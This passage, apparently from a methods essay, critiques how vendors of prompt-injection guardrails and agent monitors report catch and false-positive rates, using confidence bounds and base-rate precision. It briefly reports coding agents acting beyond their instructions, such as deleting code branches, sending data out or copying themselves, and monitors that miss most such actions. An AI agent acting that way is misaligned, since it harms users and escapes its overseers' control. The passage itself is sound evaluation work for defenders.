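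All 27 later blocks came from the output guard, which should have been checking responses but was running on the start of each input. It reacted to words such as "password", and 23 of the 27 texts it blocked were harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. The low 1.51% false-positive rate therefore measures a keyword check that was run on the wrong text.

The first version of the paper reported the rule engine's results as those of the complete system and ranked CASCADE against other published defences. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş corrected this themselves and drew up a ten-item reporting checklist. CASCADE is a single academic system, and commercial test sets may have fewer faults or different ones. Still, two developers with full access to their own code needed three versions to describe their test correctly, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a one-page benchmark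 is free of errors.

### Three tests, three winners

GuardionAI, Alice (called ActiveFence until 2026) and DKnownAI have each published a comparison with competitors' guardrails in which their own came first. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) presents Alice's results, and *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DKnownAI's. GuardionAI's *Agent Security Benchmark* describes its tests as "independent", although the company runs them and sells the guardrail that came first.

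| | GuardionAI's test | Alice's test | DKnownAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test material | 30 categories of attack; size not stated | Over 28,000 prompts in 13 languages | 1,018 items from eight public datasets |
| Who labelled it | Not stated | Not stated in the summary | The vendor relabelled every item |
| How rivals were set | "Medium to medium-high" sensitivity, attack filters only | Not stated in the summary | A different blocking rule for each product |
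| Vendor's own product: caught / false positives | 84.6% / 16.3% | 82.6% / 5.4% | 96.5% / 9.6% |
| AWS: caught / false positives | 5.7% / 0.3% | 46.3% / 9.8% | 87.2% / 10.2% |
| Microsoft Azure: caught / false positives | 27.9% / 2.4% | 27.3% / 2.8% | 83.9% / 14.5% |

The AWS row shows that its guardrail caught between 5.7% and 87.2% of attacks, depending on the test. The results differ partly because GuardionAI switched on only the filters for prompt attacks, while DKnownAI also counted AWS's filters for hate, violence and other harmful content, and used many prompts of that kind. The language of the prompts also affects the score. In Alice's test, AWS had an F1 of 0.382 in French and 0.011 in Chinese, so more Chinese prompts would have lowered its overall score.

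Azure's results in GuardionAI's and Alice's tests are almost the same, which suggests that the tests measured something real about Azure. AWS's results varied much more, possibly because its detector for prompt attacks has a sensitivity setting and Azure's doesn't.

The choice of metric also helped GuardionAI. Its product flagged about one in six harmless prompts, the highest rate of the four products with results. But GuardionAI ranks products by F1, which depends on the share of attacks in the test. The published precision figures imply that nearly 6 in 10 prompts were attacks. If only 1 in 100 were attacks, the same catch rates and false-positive rates would put Azure first, with an F1 of about 0.15 to GuardionAI's 0.09. In an earlier test, built partly from its partners' attack exercises, GuardionAI gave its own product an F1 of 0.97 and Lakera's 0.86. The current table lists Lakera but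 gives no results for it.

DKnownAI's test is the best documented of the three and shows the smallest lead. DKnownAI caught 822 of 852 attacks, and Lakera caught 812. On the 166 harmless items, DKnownAI beat AWS by one verdict. All 1,018 items came from datasets of harmful prompts, and DKnownAI's staff decided which 166 were actually harmless. This produced usefully difficult harmless cases, but if the staff applied the same policy that the product follows, their labels would favour it. The test also used different blocking rules for different products. Li and colleagues counted an Azure result as a block if it reported any harm above zero, which made Azure as strict as possible, but counted a Lakera result only if Lakera reported high confidence. A looser rule might have closed Lakera's gap of 10 attacks but caused more false alarms.

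The winners may still have deserved to win. GuardionAI caught three times as many attacks as Azure, and a specialist may have built a better detector. In its own testing, NeuralTrust led AWS by 18 points and Azure by 59 at matched false-positive rates. But a vendor that comes third in its own test has little reason to publish the result, so even if every vendor ran a fair test, most published results would show the vendor in first place.

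Vendors could swap test sets to help separate product quality from test design. If GuardionAI's product still led on Alice's prompts, with each competitor choosing its own settings and every product held to the same false-positive rate, its lead would more likely be due to quality than to test design. Someone outside the companies could also write new attacks after the vendors had committed to specific product versions. The three vendors' published tables don't include each other's products. Until they do, second place may be more informative than first, since a vendor has no reason to design a test that favours a competitor. Lakera came second on F1 in GuardionAI's earlier test and second on catch rate in DKnownAI's, which is modest evidence in its favour.

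### Gate AI, a more careful attempt

Constellation Network sells a guardrail called Gate AI. Its engineers Goehausen and Sousa tested it on 12,111 cases from 16 public benchmarks, so the company didn't write the attacks, and they used the same threshold throughout. Gate AI caught 95.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.0%. It ranked first on 8 benchmarks, and the paper also reports the ones where it did badly, including one where it ranked seventh.

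Goehausen and Sousa looked for most of the faults described above. They checked for near-duplicates on both sides of a split and for signs that Gate AI was simply reacting to long prompts. Like Fomin, they held out each benchmark in turn. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Gate AI's F1 fell only from 97.4% to 94.6% in this test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), an outside paper on detectors facing unfamiliar attacks, cites the evaluation among recent work on how ordinary splits overstate quality.

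The small drop is evidence in Gate AI's favor, but weaker evidence than it seems. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 84.4%. F1 alone doesn't show how many false alarms Gate AI raised on unfamiliar harmless text. The company also retrained only the final decision stage for this test, so the earlier stages may already have learned from the held-out benchmark.

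Another check is hard to interpret because the company gives two different accounts of it. According to the paper, the engineers shuffled the correct labels and scored Gate AI's existing verdicts against them. Any detector would do no better than chance on that test, even one that had memorised the answers. According to the company's post, the engineers retrained the final stage on shuffled labels, which could reveal a leak.

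The comparison with Lakera is weaker than the phrase "matched false-positive rates" suggests. Only two of the seven comparisons match a measured false-positive rate for Lakera. Gate AI won both, with an F1 of 88.7% against 82.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.7%, and 83.9% against 80.9% at 29.5%, a rate few customers would tolerate. To match the rates, Goehausen and Sousa re-tuned Gate AI's threshold on the same cases they then scored, which they admit is "double-dipping". For other competitors, they show a matched result only if the re-tuning improves Gate AI's score.

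Gate AI had also been trained on other parts of the same benchmarks, while Lakera's scores came from other researchers' papers. A fairer comparison would use Gate AI's results on benchmarks it was not trained on. Readers can find most of these problems only because the paper discloses its rules. The company's marketing post calls the results "the numbers a buyer can ship with", but the paper warns that the deployed product has had extra training and may perform differently.

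### What happens with new prompts

If a guardrail's developers have seen the public benchmarks, the natural check is to test it on new prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten free guardrail models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and others on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Many of the new prompts presented a request as business, research or a personal emergency. Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict such testing.

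Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, a drop of 57.2 points. Young's table lists nine of the ten models, and all nine did worse on the new prompts, though one lost only 6.5 points.

One possible cause is contamination, meaning the models had trained on the public prompts, but Young acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The models may have learned the blunt style of public attacks without having seen those particular prompts. The new attacks may also just be harder, since Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's fall.

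The labels may also reflect a different policy from the one the guardrails' developers had in mind. In one example that a guardrail was supposed to stop, a customer asks for help after missing a refund deadline because of a grandmother's death. A shop might want its chatbot to refuse this request, but a model trained to detect dangerous content is arguably right to let it through. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with each other, but this doesn't show that they were applying the developers' policy.

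The two groups of prompts also had different shares of harmless text. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. That alone lowers a lax guardrail's accuracy on the new group, even if it catches the same share of attacks in both. Young's totals are detailed enough to estimate the catch rates separately (the ranges allow for any result on the 10 new harmless prompts):

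| Model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard did do worse on this measure, whatever the cause. LlamaGuard-3-8B appears to have lost 26 points, but it caught very few attacks in either set, and about as many new ones as old ones.

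The two models whose accuracy fell least, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B, were also the most accurate on the new prompts, at about 50%. Young suggests they may be better choices where new attacks are likely. But both flagged about a third of harmless prompts, and a guardrail that flags prompts that often will catch some new attacks even if it can't tell them from harmless ones.

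## What does "zero false positives" mean?

Some vendors advertise zero false positives, meaning that their guardrail flagged no harmless prompts in testing. The claim means little unless the reader knows how many harmless prompts the vendor tested.

VectorCertain sells SecureAgent, a guardrail that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. VectorCertain's *The World's Best Cybersecurity Vendors Blocked 31% of Attacks* (2026), a press release from March, gives SecureAgent's false-positive rate as 0%. That rate comes from 13 legitimate uses of ordinary operating-system tools, all of which SecureAgent allowed. VectorCertain also tried 13 attacks in the style of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that misuses the same tools, and SecureAgent blocked them all. The same list of results includes 14,208 tests without a failure, which a hurried reader might mistake for the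 basis of the 0% rate.

VectorCertain is open about having run the test itself. It used attack scenarios from MITRE, a US non-profit that evaluates security products, and makes clear that the results aren't MITRE's. It also sensibly matched each attack with a legitimate use of the same tool, which is harder to tell apart from the attack than a random harmless action would be. However, the test included too few of these legitimate uses.

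### The rule of three

If a guardrail wrongly flags a fraction *p* of harmless actions and the cases are independent, it lets *n* harmless actions in a row through with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A fairly bad product that wrongly blocks one harmless action in 20 would therefore match SecureAgent's perfect result on 13 actions about half the time, since 0.95¹³ is 0.51.

To find out how bad a product could be before a clean result becomes really surprising, statisticians usually take "surprising" to mean a probability of 5% and solve

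(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If a test of *n* cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

For 13 cases the rule gives 23%. The rule is slightly inaccurate when *n* is this small, and solving the equation exactly gives 20.6%. The test therefore can't rule out that SecureAgent blocks one in five legitimate uses of these tools. Nothing suggests that it does, but 13 cases are too few to give a buyer evidence that it doesn't.

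The proper solution is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which also works when a test finds errors. The upper bound is the error rate at which a test would have only a 5% chance of finding as few errors as it did. With no false alarms in 1,000 harmless cases, the bound is 0.30%. With one false alarm, it is 0.47%, so a vendor that reports one error has nearly as good a result as a vendor that reports none, although "zero" looks much better in an advertisement.

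The 95% describes the method, which over many tests will set the bound too low at most one time in 20. These bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% goes towards the risk of underestimating the error rate. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% between both ends and would put SecureAgent's upper limit at 24.7%, so a vendor should say which kind it used.

| Harmless cases, none flagged | Highest false-positive rate still compatible with the result |
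|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |
| 480,000 | 0.0006%, or 1 in 160,000 |

To get below 0.1%, a vendor needs 2,995 harmless cases without a single false alarm. Getting below 0.01% takes 29,956.

### One in 160,000

Six days after the first release, VectorCertain's *Stunning AI Security Report* (2026) put SecureAgent's false-positive rate at 1 in 160,000, which is why the table includes its last row. VectorCertain attributes the figure to internal evaluations but doesn't describe any set of harmless actions used to measure it. It lists two evaluations, one with 14,208 trials and one with 11,268 tests. Even if all 25,476 cases had been harmless, one false alarm would have meant a rate of 1 in 25,476, and no false alarms would have given an upper bound of about 1 in 8,500.

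The release also mentions 1,000,000 "error-free agent process steps", which may be where the figure comes from. Elsewhere VectorCertain uses "three-sigma" confidence, or about 99.7%. At that level, a million independent cases without an error would give a bound of roughly 1 in 150,000 (two-sided) or 1 in 170,000 (one-sided). If this guess is right, the figure is an upper limit on the error rate, not a measured rate. It still depends on how many of the steps were harmless actions that SecureAgent could have blocked by mistake. The calculation also assumes the steps are independent, and steps in the same process hardly are.

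VectorCertain has published a proper confidence bound, but for missed attacks rather than false positives. In a summer 2026 release, the company reports that SecureAgent caught all 5,857 attacks in a set of 7,000 scenarios, and that its catch rate is therefore at least 99.65% at three-sigma confidence by the Clopper-Pearson method. The calculation is the same for both kinds of error. Vendors should report a perfect score this way. The stated bound is on the cautious side, because the formula gives about 99.89% for 5,857 attacks without a miss.

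The other 1,143 scenarios were presumably harmless. If SecureAgent had flagged none of them, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would have been about 1 in 380. But VectorCertain's *MYTHOS Threat Intelligence Series* (2026) reports nine false positives in a 1,000-scenario part of the set, so SecureAgent flagged at least nine of the 1,143, a rate of at least 1 in 127. The summer release still repeats the 1 in 160,000 rate, with a disclaimer that it is an internal figure.

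VectorCertain's chief executive, Joseph Conroy, argues in the same release that "a governance claim that cannot be checked is not a governance claim". He says the company publishes the size of its test set, the number of attacks, the false-positive rate and the statistical method. Those details are enough to check the arithmetic behind the catch rate, but checking the 1-in-160,000 figure also requires the number of harmless cases used to calculate it.

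### What a bound leaves out

A confidence bound covers only sampling error, the chance that a tester happened to pick unusually easy cases. It is valid only if the cases are independent and the tester drew them from the traffic the product will face.

Repeating a test doesn't create new independent cases. VectorCertain stresses in its first release that three consecutive runs gave identical results. That shows the product is consistent, but the test still covers only 13 tool uses. The release also counts 1,700 trials of whether agents comply too readily with requests, which come from 85 cases run 20 times each. Zero errors in 1,700 independent cases would give an upper bound of 0.18% on the error rate. If the guardrail gives the same verdict on a case every time, there are effectively only 85 independent trials, and the bound is 3.5%.

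It is harder to notice when the second assumption fails. NeuralTrust's detector raised far fewer false alarms on airline prompts than on energy prompts, so a test on airline prompts alone could have produced a low upper bound on its false positive rate. Testing more airline prompts would have tightened that bound without making it more useful to an energy company.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

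A vendor can get a low bound on its false positive rate by testing on benign requests that are easy to classify. For example, it could collect 30,000 requests for recipes and holiday tips, flag none of them, and truthfully claim a bound of 0.01%. That bound would not apply to requests from a customer's security team, which discusses attacks all day.

Some researchers build benign sets that are difficult on purpose. NotInject consists of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections, so a detector that reacts to the words alone will flag them. WildGuard-benign is another all-harmless set that reveals excessive blocking. Goehausen and Sousa report their own product's results on both and collect other researchers' measurements of its competitors:

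| Product | Wrongly flagged on NotInject | Wrongly flagged on WildGuard-benign |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| Gate AI | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 17.4% |

LlamaGuard-3, a free model from Meta, beats Gate AI on one set and loses to it on the other. Lakera's 12.4% is more than 60 times the top of the 0.1 to 0.2% range it advertises. Both figures could be accurate, because the advertised range comes from Lakera's internal benchmark after tuning for each customer. Gate AI also had the advantage of training on other parts of the same benchmarks.

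A difficult benign set doesn't predict the number of false alarms in ordinary use any better than an easy one. Few messages to a bank's chatbot look like NotInject prompts, so the bank shouldn't expect Lakera Guard to block 12.4% of them. The difficult set can show which harmless messages a product tends to flag by mistake. To estimate how often that will happen, the bank needs a random sample of its own traffic.

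### Other ways to reach zero

LlamaGuard-3's 0.3% false-positive rate on NotInject amounts to a single false alarm, but the model also missed nearly all the attacks on another benchmark in Goehausen and Sousa's collection. Its F1 there was 0.011 on 380 cases, which means it caught at most two attacks. Meta designed LlamaGuard-3 to detect harmful content, so it may not be suited to this task, but a vendor can produce the same pattern in any detector by raising the threshold until it flags almost nothing. A false-positive rate is therefore informative only alongside the catch rate at the same setting. VectorCertain's first release quotes a Forrester analyst, Allie Mellen, who warns that vendors claiming 100% in MITRE's evaluations may have used settings that are unrealistic in practice.

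A vendor can also report zero false positives by leaving out legitimate actions that its product refers to a person for approval. CASCADE's false-positive rate looked much lower when its developers counted only blocks. A vendor whose product never blocks anything outright could report zero and still leave its customers with a long queue of legitimate actions to approve. VectorCertain calls its nine false alarms "a correct governance behavior, not an error", because SecureAgent sent them to a person for review, but it still counted them as false positives. That is the right way to count them, because an agent is interrupted when it has to wait for someone to approve a harmless action.

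Removing disputed cases can have the same effect. Suppose a guardrail flags 5 of 1,000 prompts labelled harmless, and the vendor rereads those five, decides they look a bit suspicious and drops them. The vendor can now report zero false positives in 995 cases, with a bound of 0.30%. The bound would have been about 1% if the five had stayed in. Some of the five may really have been mislabelled, but some of the 995 that nobody reread probably were too.

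A vendor can also fix the product instead of the test set. It finds out why the guardrail flagged those five prompts, adjusts a rule or the threshold, runs the test again and gets zero. Customers benefit from the repair, and the new version does pass all 1,000 prompts. But the rule of three no longer applies, because the vendor used those prompts to adjust the product, so they are no longer a random sample of the harmless prompts it will receive. To apply the rule again, the vendor needs new harmless prompts.

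### How antivirus testers count false alarms

Antivirus products also flag harmless programs by mistake, but testers rather than vendors decide in advance what counts as a good result. Virus Bulletin, a British testing company, runs the VB100 certification for Windows security products. To pass, a product must detect at least 75% of the malicious files and wrongly flag no more than 0.05% of the clean ones, according to the company's *VB100 for vendors*. The clean files come from Virus Bulletin's own collection of legitimate program installers and the files they create.

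Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Test Report* (2026) on Threatbook's OneSEC is a good example of a zero reported with context. OneSEC raised no false alarms on 100,000 clean files, where the rules would have allowed 50. It also detected 1,756 of 1,819 malicious files (96.54%) in the same test, so it didn't avoid false alarms by flagging nothing. The rule of three puts its false-positive rate below about 1 in 33,000. That bound is generous to OneSEC, because files from the same installer are not independent, and it is still far too weak to support a claim of 1 in 160,000.

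Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures* describes an older version of the VB100 test in which a product had to raise no false alarms on the clean files. Every file the tester adds makes such a test harder to pass, so the same product could pass with a small clean set and fail with a large one. Permitting a certain rate of false alarms avoids this problem, because a larger set then only measures the rate more precisely.

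Virus Bulletin can still remove files from a VB100 test after the results are in. Under its test plan (Virus Bulletin, 2025), it checks the candidate files once it has collected the data, discards doubtful ones, and then gives vendors at least a week to object. Vendors have little reason to object to anything except their own product's apparent mistakes, so corrections will tend to favour them. But Virus Bulletin makes the decision, under a procedure it published beforehand.

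Virus Bulletin also sells private tests, but a vendor can't switch a test between private and public after seeing the result. Without such a rule, a vendor could run several small tests and publish only a clean one. The imaginary product that wrongly blocks one action in 20 has a 51% chance of a clean result on 13 cases. If its vendor runs four separate tests of 13 fresh cases each, the chance of at least one clean result is 94%.

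Testers disagree about how to weigh false alarms. text/plain's *Security Product Efficacy* (2025), a post on a software blog, argues that wrongly blocking one file a million times usually does more damage than wrongly blocking a thousand different files once each. A vendor could therefore report very few wrongly flagged files while annoying many people. AV-Comparatives (2026), an Austrian testing laboratory, publishes estimates of how common each wrongly flagged file is but doesn't base its ratings solely on them, because it thinks a product with many false alarms on rare files is more likely to flag common ones too. Guardrail vendors face the same choice when thousands of customers send nearly identical messages, and they should say whether they count messages or distinct texts.

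AV-Comparatives currently allows 10 false alarms in its clean set before it lowers a product's score, the same limit as the previous autumn (AV-Comparatives, 2025). It thinks products should have none, but it accepts that good products can make mistakes. Vendors are less cautious in their claims. *SenseOn achieves 99% protection rate and 0 false positives* (Freeman, 2025) cites AV-Comparatives' Real-World Protection Test as the source of its zero. Buyers can look up that test, whereas VectorCertain's figure of 1 in 160,000 gives them nothing to look up, but vendors should still report the number of clean cases alongside the zero.

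### An honest zero

A vendor whose test produced no false positives could report that without misleading anyone by writing, for example: "We fixed the threshold at 0.5 before the test. Version 4.0 flagged none of 3,000 emails that we drew at random from a bank's inbox in June. Two analysts who had not seen its verdicts judged the emails harmless. We counted referrals as flags, ran the test once and removed no cases. The false-positive rate on such emails is below 0.1%, at one-sided 95% confidence. At the same threshold, version 4.0 caught 410 of 500 prompt injections."

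That is too long for a headline, but "no false positives in 3,000 emails" would be enough there. A vendor with less evidence can be just as honest in fewer words. For example, VectorCertain could have written in March: "In our own test, SecureAgent flagged none of 13 legitimate tool uses, so its false-positive rate on such uses could be as high as 21%."

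## How many of the alerts would be real in everyday use?

A customer deciding how seriously to take a guardrail's alerts can use its precision, the share of alerts that flag real attacks. Attacks are usually much rarer in live traffic than in a vendor's test, so precision will usually be lower in everyday use than in the test.

Suppose a company's AI system receives a million requests a day, and 1 in 1,000 is an attack. The company's guardrail catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, which would be a good result in most vendors' tests. It catches 950 of the 1,000 attacks, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. The company gets 10,940 alerts a day, and only 8.7% of them are real. On a test set split evenly between attacks and harmless requests, 99% of the same guardrail's alerts would be real.

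### The formula

Call the base rate *b*, the catch rate *c* and the false-positive rate *f*. Out of *N* requests, *bN* are attacks, and the guardrail flags a fraction *c* of them, which makes *bcN* real alerts. The other (1 − *b*)*N* requests are harmless, and the guardrail flags a fraction *f* of those. Dividing the real alerts by all the alerts cancels *N*:

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

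When attacks are rare, a better catch rate hardly increases the share of alerts that are real. If the guardrail in the example caught every attack, its precision would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise it to 16%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, a vendor would need to test about 3,150 harmless cases without one false alarm.

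### Test results at lower base rates

VectorCertain's *AI Security Breakthrough* (2026), a press release from May, reports an internal test of SecureAgent on 1,000 scenarios in which AI agents might copy themselves or recruit other agents. SecureAgent caught all 837 attacks and raised 5 false alarms, so 99.4% of its alerts were real. The other 163 scenarios were harmless, so the false-positive rate was 3.1%. A reader could easily take the release's phrase "5 false positives across 1,000 scenarios" to mean a rate of 0.5%, though to its credit, VectorCertain publishes all the numbers needed to calculate the correct rate.

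If 1 request in 1,000 were an attack, SecureAgent's precision would be about 3%. The estimate is rough, because 5 false alarms in 163 cases are compatible with false-positive rates from 1% to 7%, and so with a precision anywhere from 1.4% to 9%. VectorCertain's results for all seven groups of scenarios point the same way. They add up to 38 false alarms among 1,143 harmless cases, which again gives a precision of about 3%. (A newswire summary, *VectorCertain Validates 100% Detection and Prevention Against Anthropic's Mythos AI Threat Vectors*, has 30 false alarms, which would make it nearly 4%.)

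VectorCertain calls all its scenarios adversarial, so the harmless ones may look more suspicious than ordinary work, and SecureAgent may raise fewer false alarms in everyday use. The company also advertises a false-positive rate of 1 in 160,000. At that rate, 99.4% of alerts would be real even if only 1 request in 1,000 were an attack. A customer who doesn't know which rate applies can't tell whether nearly all the alerts will be real or nearly all false.

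Some researchers do adjust their results for the base rate, but they have to choose what rate to assume. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that watch coding agents for rogue behaviour, such as sending private data to outsiders. A monitor built on GPT-4.1-mini caught 95.4% of 108 rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of 108 clean ones. The researchers calculate that 60% of its alerts would be real at a base rate of 8.1%.

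The arithmetic is right, but the 8.1% base rate is the share of rogue runs in a larger test set that Felicia and colleagues built themselves. They consider it conservative because other benchmarks report higher failure rates, but such benchmarks are designed to bring out failures. If 1 run in 100 were rogue, the monitor's precision would be 14.7%, and at 1 in 1,000 it would be 1.7%. The false-positive rate is also uncertain because it is based on six false alarms. On another set of runs, the same monitor wrongly flagged 36.4% of clean runs and caught only 62% of rogue ones, which would give a precision of 13% at the 8.1% base rate. Felicia and colleagues consider the clean runs in that set artificially hard for this monitor.

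Their paper also shows how easy it is to forget the base rate. It calls alerts from a monitor built on o4-mini, another OpenAI model, "almost certainly correct" because 99% of them were right when half the runs were rogue. If 1 run in 1,000 were rogue, about 9% of the alerts would be right.

A reader can also calculate a vendor's false-positive rate from its precision. Kumar (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers*, tested Pangea's prompt-injection detector for TrueFoundry, whose software connects customers to various guardrails. The detector caught 99% of 200 attacks with a precision of 75%, so it must have flagged 198 attacks and 66 of the 200 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 33%. Kumar writes that it will "occasionally" flag legitimate questions about security, which understates a rate of one in three. But the harmless prompts were deliberately close in subject to attacks,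 so the rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower.

This table applies the formula to all four sets of results. The tests differed too much for it to rank the products.

| Share of cases that are attacks or rogue runs | Imaginary guardrail | SecureAgent | StepShield's GPT-4.1-mini monitor | Pangea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 94.5% | 75.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 24.8% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
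| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

### An old problem in computer security

Security researchers have known about this for decades. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the same formula to software that searches a computer network's activity logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the quality of the detector while ignoring how rare the event is.

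Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. If there were two break-ins a day and each left traces in about ten records, the base rate would be 2 break-in records in every 100,000. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need to raise false alarms on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it raised false alarms on 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

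He also expected that people would soon ignore a detector that was wrong half the time. No one had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

Researchers still make the mistake. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the base-rate fallacy fully present in 10% of them. In a survey of the papers' authors, 77% of respondents agreed that the fallacy is frequent in security papers. The two figures are compatible because the 10% excludes papers where the fallacy was only partly present, and the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. The survey is weaker evidence than the review, since only 49 of 135 authors replied.

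Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision alongside the catch rate, but they warn that precision misleads if the test contains too many attacks. A vendor that reports precision but ignores this warning can still advertise 99% precision.

### How common are attacks in real traffic?

The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is an illustration. Measuring the real rate would require finding every attack in a sample of live traffic, including those the guardrail missed. Developers more often publish the share of traffic their guardrails flag, which is easier to measure but mixes real attacks with false alarms.

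Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published such a figure for a guardrail against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long test on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting December 1, 2025. The guardrail ran in shadow deployment, meaning it scored the traffic without acting on it, and flagged 0.05% of queries, or 1 in 2,000.

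Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post about the same system, calls this a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, and doesn't report how many of the refused queries were harmless. The false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05% under either definition, but precision can't be calculated without that number. It would be 100% if every flagged query was an attack, and at most 2% if only 1 query in 100,000 was.

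The flag rate does limit how high the base rate can be, because the guardrail can't have caught more attacks than the number of queries it flagged. If it caught at least half of the attacks, no more than 1 query in 1,000 was an attack of this kind. This limit doesn't cover other attacks, such as prompt injections, which this guardrail didn't check for.

The blog post also advertises an 87% drop in refusals from the original system's 0.38%. But in the paper's comparison of systems, the previous generation has a rate of 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third. The paper's version of the older system may have used a different threshold, and flag rates depend on a developer's settings as well as its users' behaviour.

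Anthropic's guardrail for Claude Code, its coding agent, checks the agent's proposed actions and tries to stop those that go beyond what the user wanted. On 10,000 real actions, it had a false-positive rate of 0.4%, according to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's figures. That is at least seven times the rate of the weapons guardrail, but the comparison isn't very meaningful because few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, even innocently, while a coding agent routinely deletes files and changes settings. Whether it should do so depends on what the user asked for.

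The two rates also use different units. A query is one message, but a coding agent may take 100 actions during one job. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.4% per action would give a 33% chance of at least one false alarm in such a job. A vendor that reports a rate per action should say how many actions a typical job contains.

A public chatbot that strangers try to break for fun will see more jailbreaks than a tool for a company's accountants. An agent that reads email from anyone is more exposed to prompt injections than one that reads only internal documents. Base rates also change, since one attacker can send thousands of attempts in a day. A vendor can't know each customer's base rate, but it can publish a catch rate and a false-positive rate at the same threshold. Customers can use these to try several base rates in the formula.

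### The attacks that nobody reviews

Customers usually learn about a guardrail's mistakes by looking at its alerts. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a user at the payroll company Gusto who judged the Claude Code guardrail this way: "When it stopped me, it made sense." His experience is some evidence that the alerts are sensible, but it isn't evidence about actions the guardrail should have stopped and didn't.

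Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, because people rarely verify negative results. If the company in the worked example reviews only the 10,940 alerts, it will find 950 attacks, all of which the guardrail caught, so the measured catch rate will be 100%. It would also be 100% if the guardrail had caught only 500 attacks. If 10 of the 50 missed attacks do enough damage to be noticed, the measured catch rate falls to 99%, which is still too high. The measured precision of 8.7% is correct with or without those 10 attacks, because precision depends only on the alerts.

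The Claude Code guardrail may have a similar problem. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went too far, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved, such as deleting code branches after misreading an instruction. If the 52 examples came from that log, they include only mistakes that somebody noticed, and the guardrail could be worse at catching mistakes that are harder to notice.

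A stress test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* avoided this bias by labelling all 253 of the agent's actions, whether or not the guardrail had flagged them. The guardrail missed 81% of the 142 actions that it should have stopped. It flagged the other 19%, along with 19.8% of the acceptable actions, so its alerts were no better than chance at picking out the bad ones. Anthropic's 17% miss rate could still be right, because the testers varied how specific and how risky the instructions were, and they relied largely on Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, for the labels, with some human checking. But the gap is large enough that a customer shouldn't expect a 17% miss rate in its own work.

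#### Looking for misses

Checking a random sample of the requests that the guardrail let through is a slow way to find the attacks it missed. In the worked example, it lets through 989,060 requests a day, of which 50 are attacks, or about 1 in 20,000. Reviewers would have to check about 59,000 randomly chosen requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one attack. At one request a minute, that would take nearly 1,000 hours, and a single missed attack would give only a very rough idea of the catch rate.

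Enriched sampling reduces the work by concentrating on requests that are more likely to be attacks. Suppose 20,000 of the passed requests score just below the guardrail's threshold and include 40 of the 50 missed attacks. The remaining 969,060 requests have low scores and include the other 10. If reviewers check 5,000 requests from each group, they will find 10 attacks near the threshold on average, and most likely none among the low scores.

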